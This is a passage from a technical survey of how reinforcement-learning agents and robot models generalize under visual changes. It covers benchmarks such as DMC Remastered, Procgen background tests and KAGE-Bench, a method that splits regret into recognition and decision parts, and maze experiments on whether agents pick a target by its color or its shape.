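*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) had introduced a related benchmark, DMC Remastered, shortly before. It gives each environment a "visual seed", a number that fixes its appearance. The seed selects a floor texture such as grass, sand or ice, a landscape photograph for the background, a color for the body, and small changes to the camera and lighting. A separate seed controls the starting position, so an experimenter can show the same sequence of states in millions of ways. Grigsby and Qi limited the camera and lighting changes to avoid hiding anything important.

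They trained agents on the original look of six tasks and tested each one on 100 visual seeds, with three starting positions per seed. They averaged the results over five training runs. Their measure of failure is the share of the training return that the agent loses:

$$E_G = \frac{\text{training return} - \text{mean test return}}{\text{training return}}$$

The reward of a walker trained with SAC and random crops fell from 919.3 to 28.0, a loss of 97 percent. Two other methods, which add a training task to help the network form useful summaries of the image, lost about 96 percent.

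The benchmark can also change one part of the scene and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives the returns of SAC with random crops, rounded to whole points.

| Task | Original | Light | Camera | Body color | Floor | Background | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 935 | 919 | 873 | 261 | 147 | 119 | 103 |
| Walker, walk | 919 | 830 | 518 | 551 | 31 | 106 | 28 |
| Finger, spin | 917 | 873 | 442 | 525 | 470 | 98 | 7 |
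| Cheetah, run | 713 | 322 | 259 | 471 | 128 | 311 | 20 |
| Cart and pole, balance | 987 | 963 | 878 | 655 | 565 | 422 | 219 |
| Hopper, stand | 878 | 765 | 195 | 403 | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In most tasks, a new floor or background lowers return more than new lighting or a new camera position does. The walker keeps 90 percent of its return under new lighting but about 3 percent on a new floor. The cheetah is an exception, since it loses more than half of its return under new lighting alone.

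In Grigsby and Qi's benchmark, changing the body color reduces return by between a third and nearly three-quarters, depending on the task. That is a larger effect than the color scale of 0.6 in the Distracting Control Suite might suggest, but the two benchmarks change color differently. Grigsby and Qi draw the new color from the entire range, whereas the Distracting Control Suite shifts the original color.

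Low scores are also hard to interpret. In the catching task, the agent scores 119 points with only a new background and 103 with everything changed, because the first change leaves little reward for the others to remove. In the balancing task, the pole starts nearly upright, so even an agent with no useful skill can collect reward until the pole falls. The 219 points in the last column therefore don't show that the agent kept a fifth of its skill.

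Grigsby and Qi tested whether these losses occurred because the new scenes were too hard to see by training new agents on three of the altered looks of the walker task. The two methods with additional learning tasks did well under each look. SAC with random crops did well under all but one, where it collapsed early in training. In the catching task, a comparison across more than 60 visual seeds suggested that the new looks were slightly harder than the original. The images therefore contained enough information to do the task, and the original agents failed because they had learned to interpret images that looked different.

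The networks' internal activity also suggests lost competence. On the original checkerboard floor, activity in the catching agent's network was strongest along the ball's path and at the nearest edge of the cup. On a concrete floor, some of that activity shifted away from these areas. An agent that loses track of the ball will have trouble catching it, whatever its goal.

### Old levels with new backgrounds

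Standard Procgen can't separate the effect of new backgrounds from that of new layouts, because a level's number determines both. Training on more levels doesn't separate them either, because it adds variety to both. Cobbe and colleagues state that visual generalization is a primary source of difficulty in all 16 games.

Ko and Ok modified the games to separate appearance shifts from state shifts. Their agents trained on 200 levels with a single background. In some games they also kept other artwork constant, such as the player's color and the style of the walls in CoinRun. They then tested the agents separately on the same 200 levels with new backgrounds, which is close to a pure appearance shift, and on new levels with the old background, which is mainly a state shift. The table gives the scores for PPO, averaged over five runs.

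| Game | Training | Old levels, new backgrounds | New levels, old background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 13.89 | 3.40 | 7.16 |
| Chaser | 5.49 | 0.91 | 4.54 |
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 | 11.14 |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 | 8.64 |
| Dodgeball | 7.76 | 2.17 | 3.78 |
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 11.78 | 28.26 |
| Heist | 8.82 | 4.79 | 4.07 |
| Jumper | 8.97 | 3.30 | 7.38 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 | 6.80 |
| Ninja | 9.74 | 3.56 | 8.56 |
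| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.99 |

New backgrounds lowered the agents' scores more than new levels did in nine of the 11 games, although the difference in Maze is within the variation between runs. On average, the agents kept about 43 percent of their training score on new backgrounds and 75 percent on new levels. These percentages are rough because an agent that plays at random doesn't score zero in every game.

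The most striking result is in Climber, where the agent scored 11.14 on levels it had never seen but, with a changed background, only 1.82 on levels it had already mastered. Memorization can't explain the drop, since the low score came on the memorized levels. The agent had learned skills that worked in new levels, but those skills depended on a background that has no effect on the game.

Again, the new backgrounds were playable. Ko and Ok trained other agents directly on the test backgrounds, and these agents scored 9.85 in Climber. The agents with one background scored higher, at 12.31, as one would expect if several backgrounds make learning harder.

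Training on Procgen's usual mixture of backgrounds similarly lowered training scores but clearly helped on unseen backgrounds. In Climber, agents trained this way scored 8.5 in training and 6.92 on unseen backgrounds. The comparison with 1.82 is approximate, because the two sets of unseen backgrounds differed and the usual mode also varies some other artwork. Still, the extreme loss in the table is partly due to training on a single background, which gives agents no reason to learn that backgrounds don't matter.

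### Higher scores on a newer test

Recent agents do far better on similar tests. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images of six DeepMind Control Suite tasks and tested them under seven types of visual distraction at two levels of difficulty. Five of the six tasks also appear in the Distracting Control Suite experiments. Averaged over ten seeds, their method scored 777.6 and the runner-up 752.0. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and has no special protection against distractions, scored 599.1.

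The scores of 182 and 778 are not directly comparable. The older score, 182, comes from agents that faced three distractions at once in both training and testing, while the newer one comes from agents trained on clean images and tested with a different set of distractions. Still, the scores show that changes in appearance no longer have to severely reduce a well-designed agent's performance on these tasks. Park and colleagues report that unseen camera rotations remain difficult even for the best method.

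### What a fall in return proves

The theorem of Cherepanov and colleagues implies that return can fall under a new renderer only because the agent acts differently. Other agents learned successfully from the altered pictures, which shows that the pictures were readable, so something in the original agent's training tied its behavior to the old look.

Grigsby and Qi go too far in claiming that any loss of reward in environments that vary only in appearance must come from overfitting to visual features that are irrelevant to the task. A network might find the walker's legs, which are relevant to walking, by their original color. When the color changes, that network can no longer find the legs, even though it never relied on the sky or the floor. The loss of reward shows that the agent depended on some feature of the original image, but not which one.

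A fall in return is even weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because the six tasks in the Distracting Control Suite offer few other goals that an agent could competently pursue.

The walker and cheetah tasks have no proxy goal that the agent had reason to learn. A cheetah could in principle run backward, and it would then score zero, the same as a cheetah lying on its back. But running backward never brought reward in training, so the agent had no reason to learn it as a proxy. In the finger task, the agent has to keep one hinged body turning, and there is no second body it could turn instead.

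The reward for swinging up the pole also depends mostly on posture, but it is higher when the cart is near the middle of its track. An agent might have learned to keep the cart in the middle of the picture instead. If the camera were moved, the two positions would no longer match. An agent with this wrong goal would hold the pole upright slightly off-center and lose only part of its reward, so it would be hard to tell apart, by benchmark score, from an agent that had become a little clumsy.

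In the catching task, the ball hangs from the cup by a string and is the only ball in the scene. A round patch in a video might still attract an agent that had learned to move the cup under anything ball-shaped. The reacher task comes closest to offering a rival target, because the arm must move its tip to a visible target. The Distracting Control Suite makes the floor invisible in this task, so the video fills the space around the arm and the target, and part of it could resemble the target. An arm that moved smoothly to such a patch and stayed there would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, but Stone and colleagues report only scores, which wouldn't reveal this. They also average the results for unfamiliar distractions over all six tasks, so the reacher can't be compared with the rest.

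An average score can also hide a mixture of failures. Suppose a reacher averages 500 across 100 new backgrounds. It may have been slow and inaccurate against all of them, or it may have reached the target perfectly against half and gone straight to a bright patch against the rest.

The Procgen games contain objects that could distract the agent, such as the differently colored keys in Heist or the large and small fish in Bigfish. The background test doesn't change these objects or their colors, so a new background can make the target harder to find but rarely makes another object look like the target.

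The CoinRun results support a firmer conclusion. A coin is worth 10 points and the game gives no other reward, so the fall from 9.61 to 5.42 means the agents collected the coin in about 54 percent of episodes, down from about 96 percent. The coin was at the far end of the level in both cases, so the wrong goal that Langosco and colleagues found in this game can't explain the loss. Impaired competence is therefore by far the most likely cause.

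The same reasoning doesn't work for Maze, where the cheese can be in many places. The fall in reward from 9.75 to 6.52 could come from mice that wandered or from mice that walked directly to a conspicuous tile in the new floor. Wandering seems more likely, but only a record of their routes could show which happened.

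## Experiments that measure which part of the behavior fails

In KAGE-Bench, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded each agent's return, how far it traveled and whether it finished the course. Other researchers have tested whether an agent's perception or its choice of action fails, or recorded which object a robot tried to pick up.

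### A platform game that changes one visual setting at a time

In KAGE-Env, the agent moves through a two-dimensional side-scrolling course and has to time its jumps at steps and ledges. It sees one color image of 128 by 128 pixels, with no earlier frames, and can press any combination of left, right and jump. Every episode lasts 500 steps. With the default settings, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 0.2\,\max(0,\; x_{t+1} - x_t^{\max}) - 10\,[\text{jump pressed}] - 0.1 - 5\,[\text{no horizontal movement}]$$

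Here $x$ is the agent's horizontal position, $x_t^{\max}$ is the furthest point it has reached so far, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. A perfect run covers about 500 units, which earns 100 points for progress and loses 50 for time. Just five jump presses cancel out the remaining 50 points, so even good agents usually finish slightly below zero.

Cherepanov and colleagues report the return, distance, progress and success. Distance is how far the agent ends up from its starting point, progress is that distance divided by 490, and success means covering at least 490 units.

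The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and testing settings, and the settings in each pair differ in exactly one visual parameter. For each pair, the researchers trained ten agents with different seeds, using PPO and a convolutional network, for 25 million steps each.

The table gives the averages for each group of pairs. Cherepanov and colleagues call the change of platform color "layout", although the shape of the course stays the same.

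| What changed at test | Pairs | Success, training to test | Success lost | Distance, training to test | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 to 0.11 | 86.8% | 431 to 381 | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 to 0.16 | 80.5% | 426 to 338 | 21% |
| Platform color | 1 | 0.86 to 0.32 | 62.8% | 452 to 434 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 to 0.42 | 53.3% | 463 to 323 | 30% |
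| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 to 0.56 | 30.9% | 414 to 397 | 4% |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 to 0.60 | 21.1% | 397 to 387 | 2% |

Which visual change does the most harm depends on the measure. Filters reduce success the most but reduce distance by only 11.7%. New backgrounds reduce distance the most and also cause the largest average fall in return, 818 points compared with 448 for filters.

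The losses behind these averages also vary widely between pairs. The success of agents trained against a black background fell from 0.90 to 0.01 when they were tested against random noise, a loss of 98.9%. Agents trained with one background picture and tested with another lost only 9.6%, and agents trained with three pictures did about as well on a new one (a change of -1.3%, well within the variation between seeds).

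Two of the pairs use the same plain purple, lime and indigo test backgrounds. On these, agents trained on black lost 98.9% of their success, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%. A black background may let the network treat anything that isn't black as part of the course, a rule that fails when the background has a color. A single picture contains many colors and textures, which could explain why agents trained with only one picture did so well on another.

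The researchers chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same type of agent, so that the benchmark would include both mild and severe failures. They therefore warn against treating the order of the groups as universal. Some of the filters are extreme, such as the one in the contrast pair, which uses the highest contrast shown for the environment. The agents in all nine filter pairs trained without filters, so no comparison shows how well an agent could learn from the filtered images. Part of the loss under the strongest filters may come from information missing from the images.

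### Why lost success with continued movement isn't a wrong goal

The filter results may look like goal misgeneralization because the agents kept moving purposefully but failed the task. They might have learned to keep moving, when the designer wanted them to finish.

The environment rewards agents for forward progress, so an agent that runs to the right is pursuing the intended goal. The researchers counted a run as finished if it passed a strict distance threshold. A perfect run covers about 500 units in 500 steps, and an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. When the researchers removed all color from the image, success fell from 1.00 to 0.02 while distance fell from 499 to 436, which shows that the agents still ran the right way but too slowly to finish in time.

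The default penalties allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. In color, the agents' average return of -9 corresponds to about five presses of the jump button. In grayscale, the average return was -603. Standing still for the 64 or so lost steps would lower the return by about 320 points, and the rest of the drop corresponds to about 30 jump presses. This suggests that the agents were jumping at the wrong times or in places where they didn't need to.

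Against the noise background, the agents covered only 124 units, and their average return was -1,979. If they spent the other 376 steps stuck in one place, the penalty for standing still would account for -1,880 of that return. Agents lost competence in both tests, but in grayscale they moved clumsily, while against noise they seem to have got stuck at an obstacle.

Moving forward is also weak evidence of skill in this game. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a fixed policy that ignores the image and presses right and jump at every step. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, while a policy that pressed buttons at random never succeeded. The fixed policy's average return was about -5,000, almost exactly the penalty for 500 jumps, so the success rate needs to be read together with the return.

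In 25 of the 34 pairs, the trained agents succeeded less often at test than the fixed policy. The trained agents had learned to use fewer jumps by looking at the course, and this made them more likely to fail when the course looked different.

These numbers also depend on how the researchers summarized each run. They evaluated every agent repeatedly during training, about five times per run by the published settings, and kept the best value of each measure separately for the training and test images. The test scores are therefore optimistic, since no one could pick the best version of an agent for a new background without trying it there first. The best distance and the best success rate may also come from different versions of the same agent, so the estimates above are approximate. The collapses in success are more reliable, because a best value of 0.02 means that no version of the agent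 did well.

The averages also include runs that never learned the game. In the pair where colors flicker randomly at test, success fell from 0.80 to 0.07, but the average distance rose from 407 to 421 units. The training scores vary about as much as they would if two of the ten agents had failed to learn. Such an agent might stand in front of a step forever when the image stays the same, but flickering colors could occasionally make it jump.

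### When other objects look like the agent

Adding seven shapes that looked exactly like the agent, a teal circle, caused one of the largest losses in the distractor group. Success fell by 92.0%, from 0.75 to 0.06, and distance fell by 12.8%. In a related test, success declined steadily as the number of copies increased from zero to 11.

A plausible explanation is that the agent loses track of its position. Timing a jump depends on the distance from the agent's body to the next step, and with eight teal circles on the screen, the agent may measure that distance from the wrong one.

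Other pairs partly support this. When the agent was a skeleton, adding skeletons at fixed places in the course reduced success by only 1.4%. Skeletons that stayed on the screen and moved with the agent reduced it by 31.4%, compared with 14.4% for a mixture of 27 characters that moved the same way. Both resemblance to the agent and staying in view seem to matter.

The results for recolored agents complicate this explanation. If the network found the agent by its teal color, painting the agent pink should have sharply reduced success, but success fell by only 14.1%. Perhaps the network treats any shape near the expected position as the agent when there is only one candidate, and uses color only when there are several. The benchmark doesn't include a test with seven shapes of another color, so it can't separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of clutter. Recording whether the agent's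 jumps matched the positions of the copies would provide more direct evidence.

If the explanation is correct, the agent confuses its own body with something else because of how they look, but it still has the correct goal and keeps heading to the right.

### Separating perception from choice

A different approach asks which part of the network is responsible for a failure. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agent into an encoder $\rho$, which turns the image into a short list of features, and a decision policy $\pi$, which chooses an action from those features. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return that the agent actually gets. For an agent with encoder $\rho_0$ and decision policy $\pi_0$, they split regret into two parts:

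$$R^{\text{rec}} = \max_{\rho,\pi} V(\rho,\pi) - \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi), \qquad R^{\text{dec}} = \max_{\pi} V(\rho_0,\pi) - V(\rho_0,\pi_0)$$

$V$ is the expected discounted return. The first part, recognition regret, is the loss that remains even with the best possible decisions, because the encoder has discarded important information. The second part, decision regret, is the additional loss from using the encoder's features badly.

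In a small worked example, the best possible return is 4.263. An encoder that guesses at random a tenth of the time lowers the best achievable return to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random a tenth of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

To apply this to a new appearance, Hüyük and colleagues measure how the trained agent performs in the test environment, then keep its encoder fixed and retrain only the decision policy there. The improvement is their estimate of decision regret. Finally, they train a whole new agent in the test environment, and any further improvement is their estimate of recognition regret. When they checked the method on agents with known faults, forcing agents to take random actions produced mostly decision regret, while hiding pixels produced mostly recognition regret.

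Their first test of new appearances uses Minigrid, a collection of simple grid mazes. The agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, and the door can be at the north end, center or south end of a wall. During training, the north door and its key were always red, the center pair green and the south pair blue. In the test, every key and door was gray. Color doesn't affect how the doors work, so this is an appearance shift.

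The second experiment uses a version of Pong that has no randomness and ends after the first point. The researchers added a progress bar that counts the frames. Because every training game started the same way, an agent could win by memorizing which action to take at each frame. Next to the game, they also placed an artificial image computed from the positions of the ball and paddles. In one test they changed how this image was generated, which is an appearance shift. In another they delayed the start of play without advancing the progress bar, which changes the initial state.

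The researchers also hid parts of the image from some agents to control which features those agents could learn. The table shows the results, with rewards scaled so that regret is at most 1.

| Agent | Change at test | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, full view | Gray key and door | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, false doors hide the real one | Gray key and door | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
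| Pong, full view | New artificial images | 0.699 | 0.002 | 0.696 |
| Pong, full view | Delayed start | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
| Pong, frame counter only | Delayed start | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |

In Pong, new artificial images caused almost no recognition regret. The encoder still passed on the information needed to play, and retraining the decision policy recovered nearly all of the lost reward. The same was true after a delayed start. With the counter hidden, the delay did almost no harm, so the agent with a full view must have relied on the counter even though its encoder still carried enough information about the game itself. The agent that saw only the counter had no information about the game itself, and most of its regret was recognition regret.

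The maze results are less clear because the split varied a lot between the five runs. For the agent with a full view, the standard deviation of each part was more than 0.36. Still, its total regret with an unfamiliar color was higher than that of an agent that could see neither the colors nor the real door's position. That agent's regret was only 0.279, presumably because it could search for the door.

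The two kinds of regret show which part of the network to repair, but not whether the agent had a wrong goal. Suppose the agent in the corridor example walks to the yellow gem even though its encoder captures both shape and color. Retraining its decision policy would send it to the line, so the method would assign the failure to decision regret. It would do the same for an agent with an intact encoder that merely wandered. In the maze, an agent facing a gray door might go straight to where the red door used to be or bump into walls until time ran out, and the regret values would not distinguish these two failures.

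These experiments can also show when a fix reduces one kind of failure but increases another. Hüyük and colleagues reduced the size of the encoder's output in the maze task, hoping the agent would stop encoding irrelevant colors. Decision regret fell, but total regret did not improve because recognition regret rose. The smaller encoder kept the door's color and lost information that was more useful.

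### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Robot experiments can show a wrong target more directly, because an observer can see what the gripper picks up. Many recent tests use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their failures are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from reward. The tests described here add objects, move them or change the instructions, so they don't isolate a change of background or object color.

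Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, recorded separately whether a simulated robot moved its gripper close to the correct object, grasped it, and completed the task. They tested several models on 50 tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. A version of the model π0 that they trained on a single collection of robot demonstrations approached the correct object in 100% of episodes on the original tasks, grasped it in 87.2% and completed the task in 68.1%. On tasks with additional objects in view, the rates were 84.7%, 61.8% and 25.2%. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the failures with additional objects happened after the robot had approached the correct object.

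The approach rate is a lenient measure because the gripper only has to come near the correct object once during the episode. Fang and colleagues therefore also recorded, for two tasks, whether the robot moved any other object. In the carrot task, this almost never happened when they only added distractors. It became common when they added a toy rabbit and replaced the word "carrot" with a description of a rabbit's favorite vegetable. In the other task, the robot had to pick up a carton of orange juice, and all the models often moved the wrong object when an orange was nearby. These robots seem to have chosen the wrong target because the instruction was ambiguous to them.

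Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) found in *Distracted Robot* that visual clutter alone can make robot models fail more often. They added one to 12 household objects to simulated scenes and removed any that would make the instruction ambiguous. They tested five models trained on robot demonstration data. The success rate of one, π0, fell from 0.711 to 0.470, and that of another, SpatialVLA, fell from 0.587 to 0.240.

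The researchers sorted the failures by whether the robot failed to reach the target, failed to grasp it, or failed afterward. They report that robots that failed to reach the target often grasped the wrong object. One robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a blue, box-shaped can of Spam instead of a green, cylindrical can of 7UP. Simple color matching can't explain the second mistake, because the cans were different colors. Other robots failed without choosing a wrong object. One passed over the target can, and another repeatedly grasped and released its can without lifting it.

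Clutter changes more than appearance, however. The robots touched a distractor in most episodes (84% for π0), and the added objects sometimes blocked part of the camera's view of the target. Rasouli and colleagues show that wrong targets and clumsy movements can both occur in the same kind of scene, but they can't attribute either to appearance alone.

In a broader analysis, *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorted robot failures into ten categories by having experts watch the robots. One category was confusing one object with another, but the most common problem was failing to grasp. The study also mixed many causes of failure.

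*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), which studied models fine-tuned on particular tasks, gives the clearest robot example of competent behavior toward the wrong target. When the researchers changed the instruction, the robot often carried out a different task it had learned from demonstrations. In another test, it chose the wrong object and followed it to a new position. The robot could evidently still see and control its arm. This resembles goal misgeneralization, although the researchers changed the instructions and object positions, not the appearance.

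Even a record of the robot's movements doesn't always show why it failed. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that robots can fail to reach a moved object in similar ways whether or not the model has correctly linked the object's name to its place in the image. In one set of tests with moved objects, an intervention raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% without changing the model's parameters, so at least some of those robots already had the skill to complete the task but had been using it in the wrong place.

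## Choice tests between color and shape in a maze

Wrong goals are complicated to study in robots that learn from demonstrations and follow written instructions. A simpler test is to train an agent by reward to reach one object, then let it choose between an object with the same color and another with the same shape. If the agent goes efficiently to either, it has kept its competence, and its choice is a clue to how it recognized its target.

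### Red doors and green arrows

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains an early version of this test, in the form of a thought experiment. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but in those mazes a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would give exactly the same results. The agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It might reliably go to the blue doors or to the red objects, and a footnote adds that it might also fail to generalize at all.

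Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on networks that search internally for actions that serve some objective. The red-door example doesn't depend on such a search, and Shah and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without one.

A variant from later in 2019 marks the exit of every training maze with a green arrow. The agent then enters a larger maze where the arrow is not at the exit. It could get lost because it can only solve small mazes, or it could navigate well and end up at either the exit or the arrow.

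In both examples, competence and choice of target are separate questions. *2-D Robustness*, a short note from the same year, made the separation explicit by proposing two scales for behavior in new situations, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective. At the time there was no obvious way to measure either. As a practical starting point, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) suggested training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives conflict.

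### The yellow gem and the red line

jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported the first results in June 2021, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow gem in Procgen's Maze game, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star. They attributed this to the agent's inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

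In the version that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, which used different objects, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and their layouts, backgrounds and goal positions varied. Because the line could be anywhere, the agent couldn't succeed by learning a fixed location, which had worked when the cheese was always in the corner.

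The test mazes replaced the yellow line with two objects in random places, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the line. Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding the opposite cases, where an agent heading for the line had to pass through the gem, so the figure may be slightly too high. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but usually navigated well.

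The test adds a second object, so it isn't a pure appearance shift. A pure version would include both objects in training and swap only their colors at test. Still, the color that identified the target in training now belongs to the other object, and this kind of change can reveal a wrong goal.

### Lines that disappeared from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the experiment and found a flaw in it. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square is only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

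An agent may therefore have taken the gem simply because it couldn't see the line. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it can see both or neither. It would take the gem in this share of the levels:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{2} = 0.65$$

Unequal visibility could therefore explain a good part of the preference for the gem, but probably not all of it, since 89% is well above 65%.

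The flaw also affects training. If the target was invisible in about half the training levels, the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, as well as how to recognize the line. Less seriously, the gem and the original line were slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

To remove these differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that they stayed visible after shrinking. They used only pure colors, whose red, green and blue values are each either 0 or 255. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ended the episode.

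Training one agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 40 hours for the original mazes. This made it possible to train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in seed, each tested on the same 1,000 new levels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by average episode length. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach an object, while one that moves at random needs about 96. The average is sensitive to a few bad levels. With the original limit of 500 steps per episode, an agent that takes four steps in 80% of levels and gets stuck in the rest would average about 103 steps and look worse than random. They acknowledge this weakness but report that agents rarely behaved this way.

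Preference was measured by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Since an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other, another test paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches the gem first in 80% of levels may therefore be heading for the gem every time.

### Changing the color of the line

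The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on the game's usual textured backgrounds. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference.

This is stronger evidence than the original 89%, because both objects were visible and competence was measured separately for each agent. It shows that an agent can still navigate skillfully while a feature of an object's appearance determines where it goes.

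The agents don't seem to have been simply looking for yellow, because the color of the line affected their choices even though the gem always had exactly the color they were trained on. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, but some of them lost competence.

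Their explanation starts from how a computer stores color. Each pixel has three numbers, for its red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), red is (255, 0, 0), green is (0, 255, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). The network receives the three channels as separate grids of numbers, so a yellow line appears in both the red grid and the green grid, and the agent can find it using either one.

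Reward doesn't favor either channel, so which one an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary. The table shows what two idealized agents, each using a single channel, could detect on a black background.

| Choice at test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both objects | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both objects |
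| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Only the gem |

This would explain why agents trained the same way made different choices when the line was green. An agent that relied on the red channel couldn't detect the line and went to the gem, while one that relied on the green channel could detect both.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mainly through color, but their explanation also seems to need shape. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright to an agent that uses only the green channel, so it should choose each about half the time if it ignores shape. Many agents preferred the line, and only its shape made it more similar to the training target than the gem was. The choice of channel may therefore determine which objects an agent can detect, and shape may determine which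 one it chooses when it detects both.

### Removing the textures

On textured backgrounds, far more agents chose a green line over the gem than chose a red one. The two colors should have given similar results if the choice between the red and green channels were completely arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures caused the difference. Their colors aren't spread evenly over the three channels, so an object can stand out more in one than in another.

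When 100 new agents were trained on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines against the yellow gem were much more alike, which supports the idea that the textures had caused the difference. This also means that a background with no bearing on the reward can influence which target an agent later chooses.

When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Those that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line didn't. The colors of the walls or the mouse might explain this difference, but no experiment tested this.

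Plain gray backgrounds also removed the difference between red and green lines. On gray, a pure-colored line is visible in all three channels, because even a value of 0 stands out against the gray. But the agents lost much more competence on gray than on black.

### How much the channels explain

The channel explanation makes a prediction about individual agents. An agent that prefers a green line to a red one presumably relies on the green channel, so it should have trouble seeing a red line and choose a yellow gem over it. An agent that relies on the red channel can see both the red line and the gem, so it should choose the gem less often.

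Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the agents trained on black backgrounds. They used each agent's preference for the green line over the red line to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). They describe the relationship as reasonably strong but weaker than they expected.

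The explanation does not account for Agent-8894, named after its seed. This agent preferred the green line to the red line, so it should have chosen the yellow gem over the red line, but it chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to recognize the line's shape and to prefer green, but that shape affected its choices more than color did.

A larger exception came from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears only in the red channel, so these agents had no arbitrary choice of channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a yellow line and a red gem, which were equally bright in that channel, and expected them to choose the line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

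One possible reason is that the yellow line also appears in the green channel, where the target never appeared in training. In related tests, agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line in more than 80% of levels. If they had simply ignored the other line, they would have reached it by accident more often, so they seem to have avoided it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated the blue and green lines as walls. If so, the green part of a yellow line might have led some agents to avoid it too, although this wouldn't explain why the agents divided so evenly.

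### What a different seed can change

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is (255, 255, 255), so the line appears in all three channels, which gives the agents more ways to solve the same task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and looked for unusual behavior. Some of the outliers were:

- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.
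- Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when it had to choose between two lines that each appeared in a single channel, but it had a strong liking for purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 didn't prefer a white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no color preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when there were two white lines in the maze.

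Of the 512 agents, Agent-439 was the only capable one that strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line, even though the gem had exactly the color of the training target and the line had only its shape. This fits the channel explanation, since a yellow line is as bright as a white one in the red and green channels. It also means that the preference for color in the original experiment isn't a general rule for these networks. Experiments from 2026 found agents in which shape outweighed color.

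Agent-9510 had trouble even though both objects looked exactly like its training target, so the presence of a second target caused the trouble. When an agent fails a choice test, an experimenter therefore can't assume that the unfamiliar color or shape was responsible. A test with two copies of the original target would help to rule out the second object as the cause.

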